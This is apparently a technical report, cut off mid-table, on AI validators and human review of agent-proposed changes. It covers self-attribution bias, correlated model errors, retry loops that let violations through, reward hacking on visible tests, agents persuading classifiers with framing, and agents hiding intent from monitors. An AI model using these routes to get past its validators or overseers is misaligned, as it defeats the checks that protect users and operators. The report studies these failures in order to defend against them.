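Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026), in *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, identified 2.8 million pull requests written by coding agents in public repositories. They found that AI products had reviewed 248,641 of them. The same product wrote and reviewed the code in 208,145 pull requests, and a different product reviewed it in 45,269, with some pull requests in both groups. The data do not show whether a person also reviewed the code.

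If products went easy on their own code, one might expect them to comment on it less. Three of the four products that reviewed both kinds of code commented on their own more:

| Reviewing product | Comments per pull request, own product's code | Comments per pull request, other products' code |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot | 2.35 | 1.49 |
| OpenAI Codex | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| Devin | 1.80 | 1.09 |
| Amazon Q | 8.08 | 4.94 |

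Most of the difference came from a small number of pull requests with many comments. The counts suggest that these products do not automatically approve their own code. They don't measure how many faults the reviews missed, because nobody knows how many faults the code contained. A reviewer that leaves three comments on a change with ten faults has missed more than a reviewer that leaves one comment on a change with one fault. Some comments may also be wrong or trivial, and the two groups of pull requests may differ in size or programming language.

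The comparison is also between products, but correlated errors depend mainly on the underlying models. Two products may use the same model, and one product may use several. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb acknowledge that they cannot test for correlated failures with their data. They propose planting known faults in realistic code and comparing reviewers that use the same model as the code's author, a related model or an unrelated one.

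### A fresh session

The easiest way to make a review more independent is to have the same model do it in a new session. One reason to separate the roles, according to Trębacz and colleagues, is that OpenAI optimises the main agent to complete tasks, which creates pressure to treat an approval as one more obstacle, whereas the reviewing agent only has to decide whether an action should run.

A new session also removes a bias that comes from the conversation. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, asked ten models to rate the risk or correctness of actions such as code changes. The models often rated an action as safer or more correct when it appeared earlier in the conversation as their own work than when a user presented the same action in a new session. In one test, this made a model five times as likely to approve a code change that followed a planted hostile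 instruction. In a new session, telling the model that it had written the change made little difference.

Tests on prepared examples can miss this bias. Khullar and colleagues measured how reliably Claude Sonnet 4 gave correct code fixes higher scores than faulty ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It scored 0.99 on fixes written by another model, but 0.89 to 0.92 on fixes it had just written.

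The benefit of a new session is less clear when the task is to find errors. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code and text and had Claude Opus 4.6 review them. A review in a new session found 27.1 per cent of the errors, compared with 28.3 per cent for a single review in the original session and 22.7 per cent for a repeated review there. On a measure that also counted false findings, the new-session review scored significantly higher than the repeated review but not the single one. This is weak evidence because Song worked alone and excluded one set of results whose records could not be verified.

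A new session cannot remove mistakes that come from the model's training. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had six small models check answers to questions about medical images, each time in a new session and without being told which model had answered. On average, the models accepted 71 per cent of wrong answers. All six were more likely to accept their own wrong answers than other models'. After adjustment for how lenient each model was and how convincing each model's errors were, the odds of acceptance were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high for a model's own wrong answers as for others'.

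Jin and colleagues also had the models answer the questions again without seeing the original answers. When the original answer was wrong, the new one repeated the error or was compatible with it in 79 per cent of cases. Larger models that check firewall rules may do better, but the experiment shows that a model can repeat a mistake even when it can't see its earlier answer.

### Withholding the proposer's reasoning

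A validator in a new session may still receive the proposer's explanation of its change. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations and tool output from its classifier. The agent could otherwise use its explanations to talk the classifier into a bad decision, for example by writing that a file "is definitely agent-owned" when it has not checked.

Anthropic tested a version of the classifier that received both the explanations and the tool output, and that version did worse on the set of real overeager actions. Anthropic suggests that a shorter record is easier to read and leaves less room for the agent's framing to influence the verdict. It has not published figures for that version, and the result does not show how much of the decline came from the explanations alone.

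*Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) tested whether models' justifications helped raters tell right answers from wrong ones, using seven models and five benchmarks. More capable models gave more correct answers, but their justifications did not make errors any easier to detect. Rewording a justification did not help either, but adding relevant outside information did. This suggests giving the validator more outside information and fewer justifications.

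The drawback is that the validator loses context. Suppose the partner's ticket does not give the monitoring service's address, and the proposer finds it in the partner's published documentation. Like Anthropic's classifier with the job name it cannot trace, a validator that sees only the address does not know where it came from and may reject a good proposal. The company could require the proposer to name its source and have trusted software fetch the page. The validator could then check the address against the page without seeing the proposer's argument, but it would again be reading outside text, which might be hostile.

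Removing the reasoning can also hide a warning sign. Anthropic notes that if an agent's actions look harmless but its reasoning reveals a harmful purpose, only a monitor that reads the reasoning would catch it. The classifier, however, can still block an action when the agent conceals its purpose, so Anthropic regards the two kinds of monitoring as complementary.

None of this helps if the validator would misread the policy in the same way on its own. For example, both agents might read "customer data" as excluding server logs, even if the proposer never argued for that reading.

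### Fixed rules and narrower questions

A fixed-rule check is useful alongside a language model because many of its misses have different causes. It compares recorded facts, so it may miss a violation because an inventory entry is wrong, for example. But someone has to turn the written policy into code, and if the company gives that job to the same model, the code may contain the same misreading of the policy and apply it every time. The programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment were also fixed code, and some of them still failed on the same inputs.

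A model can gain some of the same advantage by answering a narrower question. In Jin and colleagues' method, the model first identifies a visible detail that would distinguish the proposed answer from an alternative. It then records what the image shows without seeing either answer, and a final step checks which answer the record supports. With the same model throughout, this method accepted wrong answers 14.6 percentage points less often than the best method that simply answered the question again.

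In an early trial, this kind of check caught 23.9 per cent of the wrong answers that the model had accepted, but it also overturned 12.1 per cent of the right ones. For the firewall, the narrower question might be "Do any files on web-07 contain customers' email addresses?" A program could search the server to answer that, but someone would first have to realise that the question mattered.

### Is it better to choose a stronger validator or a more different one?

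A company can replace its validator with a more capable model or one from a different family. Trębacz and colleagues say that in OpenAI's tests, more powerful models were better at detecting risk and working out what the user wanted, though they give no figures. A stronger model should make fewer mistakes and understand complicated policies better, but it may still interpret an ambiguous phrase the same way the proposer does.

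Choosing a second model from a different company may not, by itself, make its errors much more independent. After adjusting for accuracy and other features, Kim and colleagues found that two models from the same company chose the same wrong answer only about 2 percentage points more often than models from different companies on Helm, and about 7 points more often in the larger set. The particular pair of models seems to matter more. Nogueira and colleagues used a measure where 0 means independent failures, and their pairs ranged from 0.80 for the least correlated to 2.40 for the most correlated.

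Studies disagree about whether stronger models make more similar mistakes. Kim and Goel each found that more accurate models do, while Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models' failures were more distinct from other models'. The tasks may explain the difference, since Kim and Goel used multiple-choice questions and Nogueira used programming problems, on which weak models may all fail in the same basic ways. Neither result shows what would happen with a company's own proposer and policy.

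Suppose the choice is between two validators. The stronger one comes from the same model family as the proposer, and the other differs more from the proposer but is weaker overall.

| | Stronger validator | More different validator |
|---|---|---|
| Slips missed | 2% | 10% |
| Shared misreadings missed | 75% | 30% |
| Miss rate if 5% of violations are misreadings | 5.7% | 11% |
| Miss rate if 20% of violations are misreadings | 16.6% | 14% |

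The different validator is better once misreadings make up more than about 15 per cent of violations. The stronger validator would always do better on a test made only of slips. As proposers make fewer slips, the case for a different validator grows, provided the misreadings remain.

The company could also use both models and require each to approve a proposal. If the models failed independently within each kind of violation, the miss rate with 20 per cent misreadings would fall to 4.7 per cent. But the company would have to pay for two models and would get more false alarms.

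Using different models does not always give better results. In Nogueira and colleagues' tests, groups of five programs from a single model gave fully correct results 94 per cent of the time, compared with 91 per cent for groups from different models, even though voting helped the single-model groups less. The single-model groups probably did better because the better models supplied more of their programs.

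Two different validators can also help the company improve its policy. If they disagree about whether server logs count as customer data, the wording is probably unclear, and the policy's owner can settle the question in one sentence. No disagreement will prompt that correction if both validators misread the policy in the same way.

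## What happens when a rejected proposal is revised and resubmitted?

When a validator rejects a proposal, the proposer usually gets the reasons and tries again, as the agent did with its first firewall draft. But a proposer can also revise a draft without fixing the violation. Each such resubmission gives the validator another chance to miss the violation, and over enough attempts the validator probably will.

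### What a retry can rescue

Retries limit the disruption from false alarms. At auto mode's false-alarm rate of 0.4 per cent, an agent that takes 500 harmless actions will trigger about two. If each one ended the session, few long tasks would finish. Anthropic says the agent instead has to retry once, and usually finds another way.

Many actions that deserve rejection have a safer substitute. In OpenAI's internal use, Codex found an acceptable solution after more than half of the denials it received. Wu and colleagues give an example from their tests of Caper, which runs each command in isolation before the validator judges it. A user asked for a database migration, but the project's migration command would also have deleted three tables. Caper's report showed that the database had shrunk, and the validator blocked the command because it lost data and there was no backup. The agent then read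 the migration script, backed up the database and ran only that script, which left the tables intact.

In Wu and colleagues' 102 tasks with a hidden destructive command, the agent finished 60.8 per cent safely with Caper and 17.6 per cent with no validator. The benefit depends on whether the task can be done safely. On SABER, a benchmark of 682 tasks that includes inherently dangerous requests, the agent finished fewer tasks safely with Caper (48.6 per cent) than without it (57.4 per cent). With Caper, it declined or stopped to ask roughly twice as often, and harm fell from 19.7 to 6.7 per cent. Wu and colleagues did not test an attacker who adapts to the validator.

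### Five attempts at a 10 per cent miss rate

Suppose every version that the proposer submits violates the policy, and the validator misses each one independently with probability *m*. The chance that at least one of *k* versions passes is:

1 − (1 − *m*)ᵏ

With a miss rate of 10 per cent, this gives:

| Attempts | Chance that a violating version passes |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 3 | 27% |
| 5 | 41% |
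| 10 | 65% |
| 20 | 88% |

The proposer changes something after each rejection, and the loop stops at the first version that passes, so the violations that get through are the ones the validator misses. This can happen without the proposer intending to deceive. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) makes the same point about choosing among a model's outputs, which can exploit an evaluator's mistakes even if nobody trains the model against that evaluator.

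Retries make it less likely that an acceptable proposal is ultimately rejected. If the validator wrongly rejects 5 per cent of acceptable proposals and its errors are independent across attempts, the chance that it rejects the same acceptable proposal three times in a row is 1 in 8,000. Allowing retries therefore has much the same effect as making the validator more lenient.

### Why real attempts are not independent

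The 41 per cent figure could be too high or too low. If a validator always misses the same tenth of violations and always catches the rest, the chance that an unchanged violation passes stays at 10 per cent however many times the agent resubmits it.

Most validators probably fall in between. In the earlier example, the validator missed 5 per cent of slips and 80 per cent of shared misreadings. If the proposer repeats the same kind of fault each time, 23 per cent of slips and nearly all shared misreadings get through within five attempts. Together these make up 38 per cent of all violations, compared with the 67 per cent that would get through if each attempt independently had the overall miss rate of 20 per cent.

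Giving the proposer reasons for a rejection can raise or lower the figure. A reason such as "This rule has no expiry date" lets the proposer correct a mistake immediately. But reasons also show the proposer what the validator checks, and a proposer that changes only those features could do better than 41 per cent.

Proposers may resubmit changes that have already been tested. In *Visible but Not Avoided*, Chen, Chen and Vong (2026) had three models improve a phone-operating agent by choosing from a list of 40 edits. Although the models could see which of their recent choices had failed, 28 to 63 per cent of their valid proposals repeated a combination that the system had already tested. Telling the models in one added sentence that the listed edits were already in use or had been tried and rejected cut repeats by 16 percentage points compared with a neutral list of the same edits. The experiment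 checked proposals with a test score rather than a policy validator, but the result suggests that a validator should tell the proposer plainly when a proposal has failed.

A fixed-rule validator gives an identical proposal the same verdict each time, so resubmitting it unchanged gains nothing. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) describes a test in which a fixed gate refused an agent's forbidden request seven times, although the agent tried different credentials. A validator with an independent 10 per cent chance of missing each request would have let at least one through about half the time. A company that uses a language model as its validator can get some of this consistency by having the router compare proposals' fingerprints and refuse exact repeats, though any edit would get around this check.

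A revised proposal can still pass a fixed rule without serving the rule's purpose. If the firewall policy requires an expiry date but sets no maximum, a draft that expires in 2099 will pass. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured a similar gap in programming. It gave coding agents 30 large tasks, each with a full specification and a set of visible tests, then used hidden tests to check whether the features also worked together, as the specification required. Claude Code passed nearly all the visible tests but scored about 43 to 48 percentage points lower on the hidden ones.

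More attempts did not reliably close the gap, and the worst gaps often widened. Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap *reward hacking*, meaning the agent raises its score without doing what the score is supposed to measure. Some of it may instead come from the difficulty of making many features work together. Either way, a reviewer who saw only the visible tests would have approved programs that did not work.

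### Why later passes deserve less trust

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) make the general argument about repeated attempts in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*. They studied *resampling*, in which a model writes one solution after another until one passes a check. The models wrote short programs, and the check was the limited set of tests that came with each exercise. A much larger set of tests then showed which of the passing programs were correct. A wrong program that passed the first set corresponds to a validator's miss.

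The share of wrong programs among those that passed rose with the number of attempts, even though each attempt was fresh and the model received no feedback. This happened because exercises differ in difficulty. Models solve the easy ones within a few attempts, so the remaining exercises are mostly hard. The model writes few correct programs for those, so a larger share of the programs that pass is wrong.

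Their mathematical model has two kinds of task, easy (1) and hard (2). If *p* is the share of tasks of each kind and *β* is the chance that the check rejects an attempt at one, the chance that a task is hard after *k* − 1 rejections is:

*p*₂*β*₂ᵏ⁻¹ / (*p*₁*β*₁ᵏ⁻¹ + *p*₂*β*₂ᵏ⁻¹)

For Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, they found that 42 per cent of tasks were hard. The model solved 87 per cent of easy tasks and 13 per cent of hard ones on a single attempt. The tests passed every correct program and 25 per cent of wrong ones, so *β* is about 0.10 for easy tasks and 0.65 for hard ones. The chance that a task is hard rises from 42 per cent to 83 per cent after one rejection and 97 per cent after two. The table shows the implied figures for each attempt, counting only the tasks that reach it.

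| Attempt | Correct program passes | Wrong program passes | Share of passes that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 56% | 11% | 16% |
| Second | 26% | 19% | 42% |
| Third | 15% | 21% | 58% |

By the third attempt, a program that passes is more likely to be wrong than right, although the tests are as strict as before. With these values, a second attempt is worthwhile only if the harm from accepting a wrong program is less than about 1.4 times the benefit of accepting a correct one. When Stroebl and colleagues set the harm at four times the benefit in their experiments, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models they compared. When the harm was high enough, it was best not to use the model at all.

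These models are old, and a company's own figures will differ. Feedback would also change the figures, because a proposer that understands why it was rejected may solve a hard task on its second attempt. But the pattern only requires that some requests be harder than others. A firewall change that passes on its third attempt probably came from a difficult ticket, so an engineer has reason to trust it less than one that passed the first time.

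### Revising for a model judge

When agents revise their work to satisfy a language model, the model may approve more of it even though the work is no better. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) reports on several months of running systems in which one model rewrote an agent's instructions and other models judged the results. In one case, the share of answers whose reasoning the judge accepted rose from 23.1 to 80.0 per cent, but the agent became no better at identifying defects. The new instructions had only brought its wording closer to what the judge tended to accept.

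Wahi's system also used a separate model to approve each change to the instructions. A rejected change went back with reasons, for up to three attempts. Over about fifty rounds, the system reversed six changes that this model had approved, because of tests run after they took effect. One of them had cut a pass rate from 88.9 to 33.3 per cent. Wahi worked alone and mostly with small sets of cases. Nobody else can check the figures because Wahi cannot release the systems.

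Proposals that are revised and resubmitted to a model reviewer tend to be accepted eventually. *AstroReview* (2025) describes a system that reviews and refines requests for telescope time. The chance that its model reviewer would accept a request rose from about 33 to 99 per cent after one revision. In *FormaTheoria* (2026), agents translated 14 sections of mathematics into a language that a computer can check. A reviewing agent sent 11 of them back at least once and accepted all 14 within four rounds. In *LLM-REVal* (2025), model reviewers had accepted every model-written paper by the third round, but they had still not accepted 5 per cent of the human-written papers after the sixth.

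Some of the improvement is surely real, since reviewers do find faults that authors can fix. But it is measured by the reviewers' own verdicts, which would also improve if authors merely learned what the reviewers liked. In *HLER* (2026), which describes agents that write economics papers, the reviewing agent's average score rose from 4.8 to 6.3 out of 10 across 12 runs. Clarity gained 2.1 points and novelty only 0.3, which suggests that revision mainly improves what is easy to change.

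### Limiting the loop

The most common safeguard is to stop after repeated denials. Claude Code's auto mode turns to the user after three denials in a row or twenty in a session. OpenAI says that Codex ends the agent's turn after three in a row, or ten within the last fifty reviews. Any review that does not end in a denial resets Codex's count of consecutive denials, so an agent that does other work in between can make more than three attempts. If a reviewer misses 10 per cent of violations and each attempt is independent, a violation has a 27 per cent chance of passing within three attempts and an 88 per cent chance within twenty.

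These limits cause few unnecessary interruptions. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4 per cent, an agent would take about 5,000 harmless actions, on average, to reach twenty denials. But neither company's account includes evidence for its numbers. The limits also count denials of every kind, whereas the danger comes from repeated attempts at the same outcome. Counting those attempts separately would be better, but a person or a system would have to decide which proposals would have the same outcome.

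Some evidence suggests that agents need an outside limit. In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) tested twelve coding agents under operating-system restrictions that the agents discovered only through error messages. Blocked agents retried, looked for another route or gave up. Most of the additional failures came from agents running out of time or finishing with a wrong solution, and few from agents stopping early. Under the strictest restrictions, the cost per task rose by 16 to 167 per cent, depending on the agent.

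OpenAI also monitors Codex for attempts to game its reviewer, but Trębacz and colleagues caution that Auto-review does not protect against a model that strategically hides its intent.

Another safeguard is for the validator to name the rule but not the threshold. For example, it could say that an opening lasts too long without giving the 90-day limit, so that the proposer has to consider how long the partner needs access instead of asking for 89 days. Caper's reasons similarly name the boundary a command crossed or the harm it would do. None of these studies compares such reasons with more detailed ones.

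Withholding thresholds can also cause avoidable rejections. In Wahi's system, the instructions allowed the proposing model to add up to three new examples per change, but a fixed check rejected any change with more than one. Two changes were rejected because the model had followed its instructions. It seems better to publish the limits in the policy, since honest proposers need them, and withhold only the score at which a model validator changes its verdict.

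A company could also show the human reviewer every rejected version. An engineer who sees that the validator rejected two drafts for exposing customer data would know what to look for in the third. Codex comes closest to this. It keeps up to ten recent denials that the user can open and overrule, but it does not attach them to a later action that passes. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic reports testing whether a history of rejections helps people catch more violations. Under escalation-only review, no person would see the history of a change that passed, so the router would need a rule that sends a change to an engineer if it passed only after, say, two rejections.

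The safeguard with the best evidence is a final check by a validator that took no part in the revision loop. SpecBench's hidden tests served as such a check and exposed failures that the visible tests had missed. Wahi's tests after each change caught six mistakes that the approving model had let through. If five attempts give a violation a 41 per cent chance of passing, and an independent final validator misses 10 per cent of the violations that reach it, the chance falls to about 4 per cent. A final validator that tends to miss the same violations as the first will catch fewer.

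The final validator also has to judge differently from the first, and using fresh cases does not guarantee that. On Wahi's largest set, the system used 81 cases to guide the revisions and held back the other 19. The pass rate rose by 11.1 percentage points on the first group and 10.5 on the second, which suggests that the new instructions were not simply overfitted to the first group. But the same model judged both groups, so both rates would also have risen in this way if the instructions had merely matched that model's scoring biases.

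The final validator's reasons must not go back to the proposer, because the proposer can then start revising to satisfy that validator too. For the same reason, Wahi's system reports only the overall pass rate on the held-back cases, not which ones failed. In the firewall pipeline, a rejection by the final validator would go to the engineer, along with the earlier drafts.

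## How does the human reviewer's job change?

An engineer without a validator reads every proposed change and checks everything about it. If a validator checks the changes first, she may either keep reading nearly all of them but seldom find a violation, or read very few and spend the rest of her time on exceptions, appeals and the policy itself.

### 10,000 proposals under three arrangements

Suppose the company's agents submit 10,000 proposals, and 100 of them (1 per cent) violate the policy. The validator has a miss rate of 10 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. It flags 189 proposals, of which 90 are violations and 99 are acceptable. It passes the other 9,811, of which 10, or about one in 981, are violations. Suppose also that no flagged violation takes effect, and that the engineer catches half of the violations among the passed proposals she reads.

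| Arrangement | Proposals she reads | Working days, at 50 a day | Violations that take effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| No validator | 10,000 | 200 | 50 |
| Pre-screening | 9,811 | 196 | 5 |
| Escalation-only review | 189 | 4 | 10 |
| Escalation-only review plus a 5% audit | about 680 | 14 | 10 |

Pre-screening lets through the fewest violations but saves the reviewer almost no reading. She would come across a violation about once in 20 working days and catch one about once in 40. Escalation-only review takes her four days, and nearly half of what she reads is a real violation, but twice as many violations take effect as with pre-screening.

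The audit gives her about 491 more proposals to read. Each missed violation has a 5 per cent chance of being in the sample, and she notices half of the violations she reads, so she has a 2.5 per cent chance of finding any given one and a 22 per cent chance (1 − 0.975¹⁰) of finding at least one of the ten. If the audit comes after execution, all ten still take effect, but she can undo any she finds and look for similar ones.

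The figure for escalation-only review depends heavily on the assumption that no flagged violation takes effect. The engineer must be able to release flagged proposals, because 99 of the 189 are acceptable. If she releases one in ten of the flagged violations, 9 more take effect and the total rises to 19. If she releases half, the total is 55, which is worse than having no validator.

A company can limit this damage by making some rejections final. Anthropic does this in Claude Code's auto mode for actions that send code or secrets to an outside destination. The user can't approve such an action within auto mode, so she has to switch modes or run the command herself.

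### Review loads in practice

OpenAI's Auto-review, which is close to escalation-only review, may send few actions to a person. In the illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions described earlier, the reviewing agent checked 720 and denied 7, and only 3 reached the user. Manual approval would have interrupted the user 240 times as often. Trębacz and colleagues report that the usual figure is about 200 times, and note that the ratios depend on the task and the sandbox settings.

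The snapshot does not show how many of the 7 denied actions were dangerous. At Auto-review's measured false-alarm rate of 0.9 per cent, 720 harmless actions would produce six or seven denials, so most of the 7 could have been false alarms. A user in this position may get very little practice at recognising a real violation.

Most companies are unlikely to move to such an arrangement all at once. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed a mid-sized software company whose technology chief set a target in June 2025 of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company reached the target in April 2026, when AI tools were writing about 90 per cent of its pull requests. Total pull requests had grown to 3.1 times their early 2025 level, but the number of reviewers had grown to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so each reviewer had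 about twice as many to handle.

The company filled most of the gap with AI reviewers. These worked mainly alongside people at first, then increasingly replaced them. Late in the study, the company began to approve some changes automatically.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| An AI review | about 19% | about 84% |
| A human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
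| Only human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |

Together with the growth in volume, these shares imply that the number of pull requests with no human review rose roughly ninefold. The number with a written comment also rose, by about two-thirds, but the comments covered a smaller share of the code. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while approvals without comment roughly doubled. These approvals were not necessarily careless, since a small, correct change may not need a comment.

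Careful human review also became slower. Before the surge, the slowest tenth of merged pull requests that received a written comment took at least 63 hours from first edit to merge. This threshold peaked at 114 hours and was still about 73 hours in 2026. Delays across the company fell mainly because fewer changes went through this kind of review.

He and colleagues found no sign of a sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that undid earlier work did not rise, and developers were not disproportionately busy fixing bugs after merging AI-written code. But these measures miss outages and code that becomes harder to maintain. The study also covers only one company, which has generous AI budgets, and it examines AI code review in general rather than checks against a written policy.

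AI review may not make the remaining human work feel lighter. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and surveyed 2,590 for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*. Respondents who had used AI for reviewing reported slightly more difficulty keeping up than those who had not, perhaps because overloaded reviewers are more likely to turn to it. Most respondents still thought AI had improved the speed and quality of their reviews. These are self-reports from a survey with a 9 per cent response rate, and the developers remained responsible for the reviews that AI helped with.

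### Exceptions, appeals and repairs to the policy

If a fixed check during pre-screening has confirmed that a firewall rule has an expiry date, an engineer has little reason to check again. She can instead ask whether the partner still needs the connection. Code reviewers report a similar shift. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 71 per cent of respondents said their reviews had moved towards design and intent, and 14 per cent disagreed. A majority also said they spent more effort checking that a change addressed the right problem.

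Reviewers did not always choose this shift. Some interviewees said that AI had removed minor faults and left them free to consider the design. But respondents also met more authors who could not explain their own changes. One interviewee used to read a reliable colleague's code less closely, but now had to scrutinise every change as if an intern had written it. An engineer who leaves the details to the validator is also less likely to notice when it misses one.

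When reviewers see only escalated cases, they mostly handle exceptions that the policy does not settle. *DoubleAgents* (Long, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a system in which an agent organises a seminar series and a human organiser approves its plans and emails. A separate check looks for replies that no policy covers. In one example, a speaker asks to present by video, the organiser answers "Zoom is allowed", and the system saves that answer as a rule for future requests.

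Saving decisions in this way saves the organiser from answering the same question twice, but it can also turn an exception for one speaker into a rule for all of them. If an engineer lets one partner keep a port open for two years because of an unusual contract, the new rule should name that partner and that contract. Otherwise, the validator may pass two-year openings for everyone.

Ten people tried the system in simulations over two days. On a seven-point scale, their comfort with letting the agent draft emails rose from about 5.7 to 6.8, and with letting it also send them from about 3 to 4.3. They did not become significantly more willing to let it send requests for clarification, which one participant said were usually outside the plan or policies. In three real deployments, the organisers kept the right to approve every action. The samples are small and the task is very different from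 network security, but the results suggest that people hand over routine cases more easily than uncertain ones.

Appeals come from people whose acceptable changes the validator has rejected. The worked example has 99 such changes. Under escalation-only review, the engineer still reads them. Under pre-screening, they go back to the agents, and she may never hear of them unless the company gives people a way to appeal. Several successful appeals about one rule are a good sign that the rule needs rewriting.

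But appeals reveal only false alarms, because nobody appeals when the validator wrongly passes a change. A company that revised its policy only in response to appeals would probably make it steadily more lenient. Audits of passed changes can reveal the violations that the validator missed. Before adopting a revised policy, the engineer should also test it on old proposals with known answers, including some planted violations, to check whether fixing one false alarm has caused new misses.

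### Deciding what the validator may settle alone

Somebody also has to choose which changes can go ahead without a person. *Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) points out that institutions already delegate authority by approving rules instead of every individual action. It calls the set of actions that an agent may take without asking a *delegation envelope*. When the system can only estimate whether an action meets the conditions, the action falls inside the envelope if:

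Pr(the action meets every condition) ≥ α(*R*)

Here *R* is the severity of the action and α is the required level of confidence, which never falls as severity rises. The company might require 99 per cent for restarting a minor service and 99.99 per cent for opening a machine that holds customer data. In the worked example, 99.9 per cent of passed proposals comply with the policy, so an average one would meet the lower threshold but not the higher one. The company would need a separate compliance rate for each kind of change, since a validator may be much worse at judging the dangerous ones.

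Standing approvals, such as the command rules in Codex and Claude Code, are a simpler way to delegate. AWS notes that the reviewer then makes her judgement when she grants the approval instead of when the agent acts. It advises companies to limit each approval to a specific command, set of arguments or resource, and either to exclude higher-risk operations or to make reviewers reconfirm them periodically. It also advises against approvals that cover every future operation of one type.

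Users often grant these approvals freely. According to Anthropic, by June 2026 nearly half of active Claude Code command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. Many of the rules were as broad as the "python" exceptions that some users inside OpenAI had made. People who wrote these rules were in effect writing a policy, though many probably saw the rules as a way to stop the prompts.

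### What the reviewer needs to see

A reviewer who sees only a command may not know what she is approving. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files. Problems with human review contributed to 105 of the incidents, mostly because users had switched off the prompts. But in 31 cases, the prompt did not give the user enough information. For instance, a request to run a script called setup.py looks routine, but the script may contain any code.

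*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) notes that an agent's actions may leave no trace in the code it produces. For example, an agent might open a port to test a program and leave it open, and a reviewer who read only the program would find nothing wrong.

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) found that developers often checked an agent's plan instead of its work, assuming that the agent had followed the plan. This saves a lot of reading, but the reviewer sees only a description of the change.

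*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends showing the exact operation and its arguments, the kinds of data involved, the sources that influenced the request and the limits of the agent's authority. For the firewall rule, the engineer would need:

- the exact rule, and which connections it would newly allow
- what web-07 stores, and when trusted software last checked
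- the ticket, and any outside text that the agent used to draft the rule
- what the validator checked, and what it could not establish
- any earlier drafts that the validator rejected
- how to undo the rule, and what undoing it would not repair

Sources disagree about whether to show reviewers the agent's reasoning. AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* recommends showing it, along with an impact assessment and a history of the agent's actions, so that the reviewer can decide quickly. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, warn that explanations can be wrong and can sway a reviewer before she has formed her own opinion. Among other remedies, they suggest having her record her view before she sees the recommendation.

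That remedy can work for the agent's reasoning, which the screen can hide until the engineer has written something down. Hiding the validator's verdict is harder under pre-screening, because she knows that every proposal she sees has passed. The company would have to mix in some proposals that the validator flagged, as in a blind re-review.

Mitchell and colleagues also suggest showing related actions in one batch. This would help with the earlier pair of changes that together exposed db-03 to the public. An engineer who received the two requests on different days might approve both, but would see the danger much more easily if they appeared together.

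Some systems let the reviewer edit a proposal as well as approve or reject it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes this option in Amazon's Bedrock Agents, where a person can change an action's settings before it runs. Editing is useful when a proposal is nearly right, but the edited version is a new proposal that nobody else has checked. It should go through the validator again because the reviewer can also make mistakes, such as mistyping an address.

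### Skills and context that reviewers may lose

Escalation-only review gives the engineer a distorted picture of the company's systems. She sees 189 unusual proposals and none of the 9,811 ordinary ones. After a year, she may no longer know what a normal firewall change looks like, which she needs to know to recognise an abnormal one.

The more work a machine takes over, the less practice its operator gets, and the less prepared she is when the machine fails. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called this an irony of automation in 1983. Mitchell and colleagues argue that AI agents have the same effect on the people who oversee them. Their position paper draws on research into other kinds of automation and early studies of AI use, so it does not measure how fast a reviewer in a validation pipeline would lose her skills.

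Developers already report some losses. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 62 per cent said reviewing felt less like an opportunity for mentoring, and 19 per cent disagreed. Half said review had become less useful for learning new coding approaches. But respondents were almost evenly divided on whether it had become less useful for keeping up with their own codebase. One interviewee was reluctant to let his review agent run unattended because reading changes was his main way of finding out what was happening in the product.

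The loss may be greater for people who have not yet learned the work. GitLab's *Working with agents* points out that junior engineers became senior engineers by doing the routine tasks that now go to agents. A company could keep its current reviewers in practice and still have nobody to replace them in ten years.

Mitchell and colleagues recommend that reviewers regularly do the underlying task without AI. For example, an engineer might write some of the firewall rules herself each month. Audit sampling could also help, because she would keep seeing ordinary changes. The 491 extra proposals in the worked example may therefore be worth reading even in months when she finds no violation.

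### How much should a person still approve?

Companies can ask a person to approve every consequential change, set approval levels according to risk, or have people supervise results instead of individual actions. The choice depends partly on the cost of a review and the cost of a violation. One in 981 passed proposals is a violation, and the engineer catches half, so she reads about 1,960 proposals for each violation she stops. If each review costs $10 of her time, reading the passed proposals is worthwhile only when the average violation would do more than about $20,000 of damage.

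#### A person on every consequential change

A leak of customer data could easily cost more than that, which is a good reason for a person to approve any change that might cause one. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves, although it reports that auto mode matched or outperformed manual review on every measure it tested. A person may also know something that no system has recorded, as with the partner's expired contract.

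People may take more care over a few large decisions than over many small ones. Claude Code's users reject 39 per cent of the plans that the agent presents for approval, but only 3 per cent of its requests to perform a single action. Some users surely reject a plan because they prefer another design, not because they see a danger, but the difference still suggests that they consider plans more actively than routine prompts. These figures don't show how many violations people catch or whether the law requires a person's approval.

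#### Approval levels by risk

The same arithmetic is an argument against requiring human approval for minor changes. A needless restart of a small service costs far less than $20,000, and reviewing it leaves the reviewer less time for more important changes. AWS sorts actions into three tiers by their impact and how easy they are to reverse. The examples and audit below are invented.

| Tier | Which actions | Example | The engineer's part |
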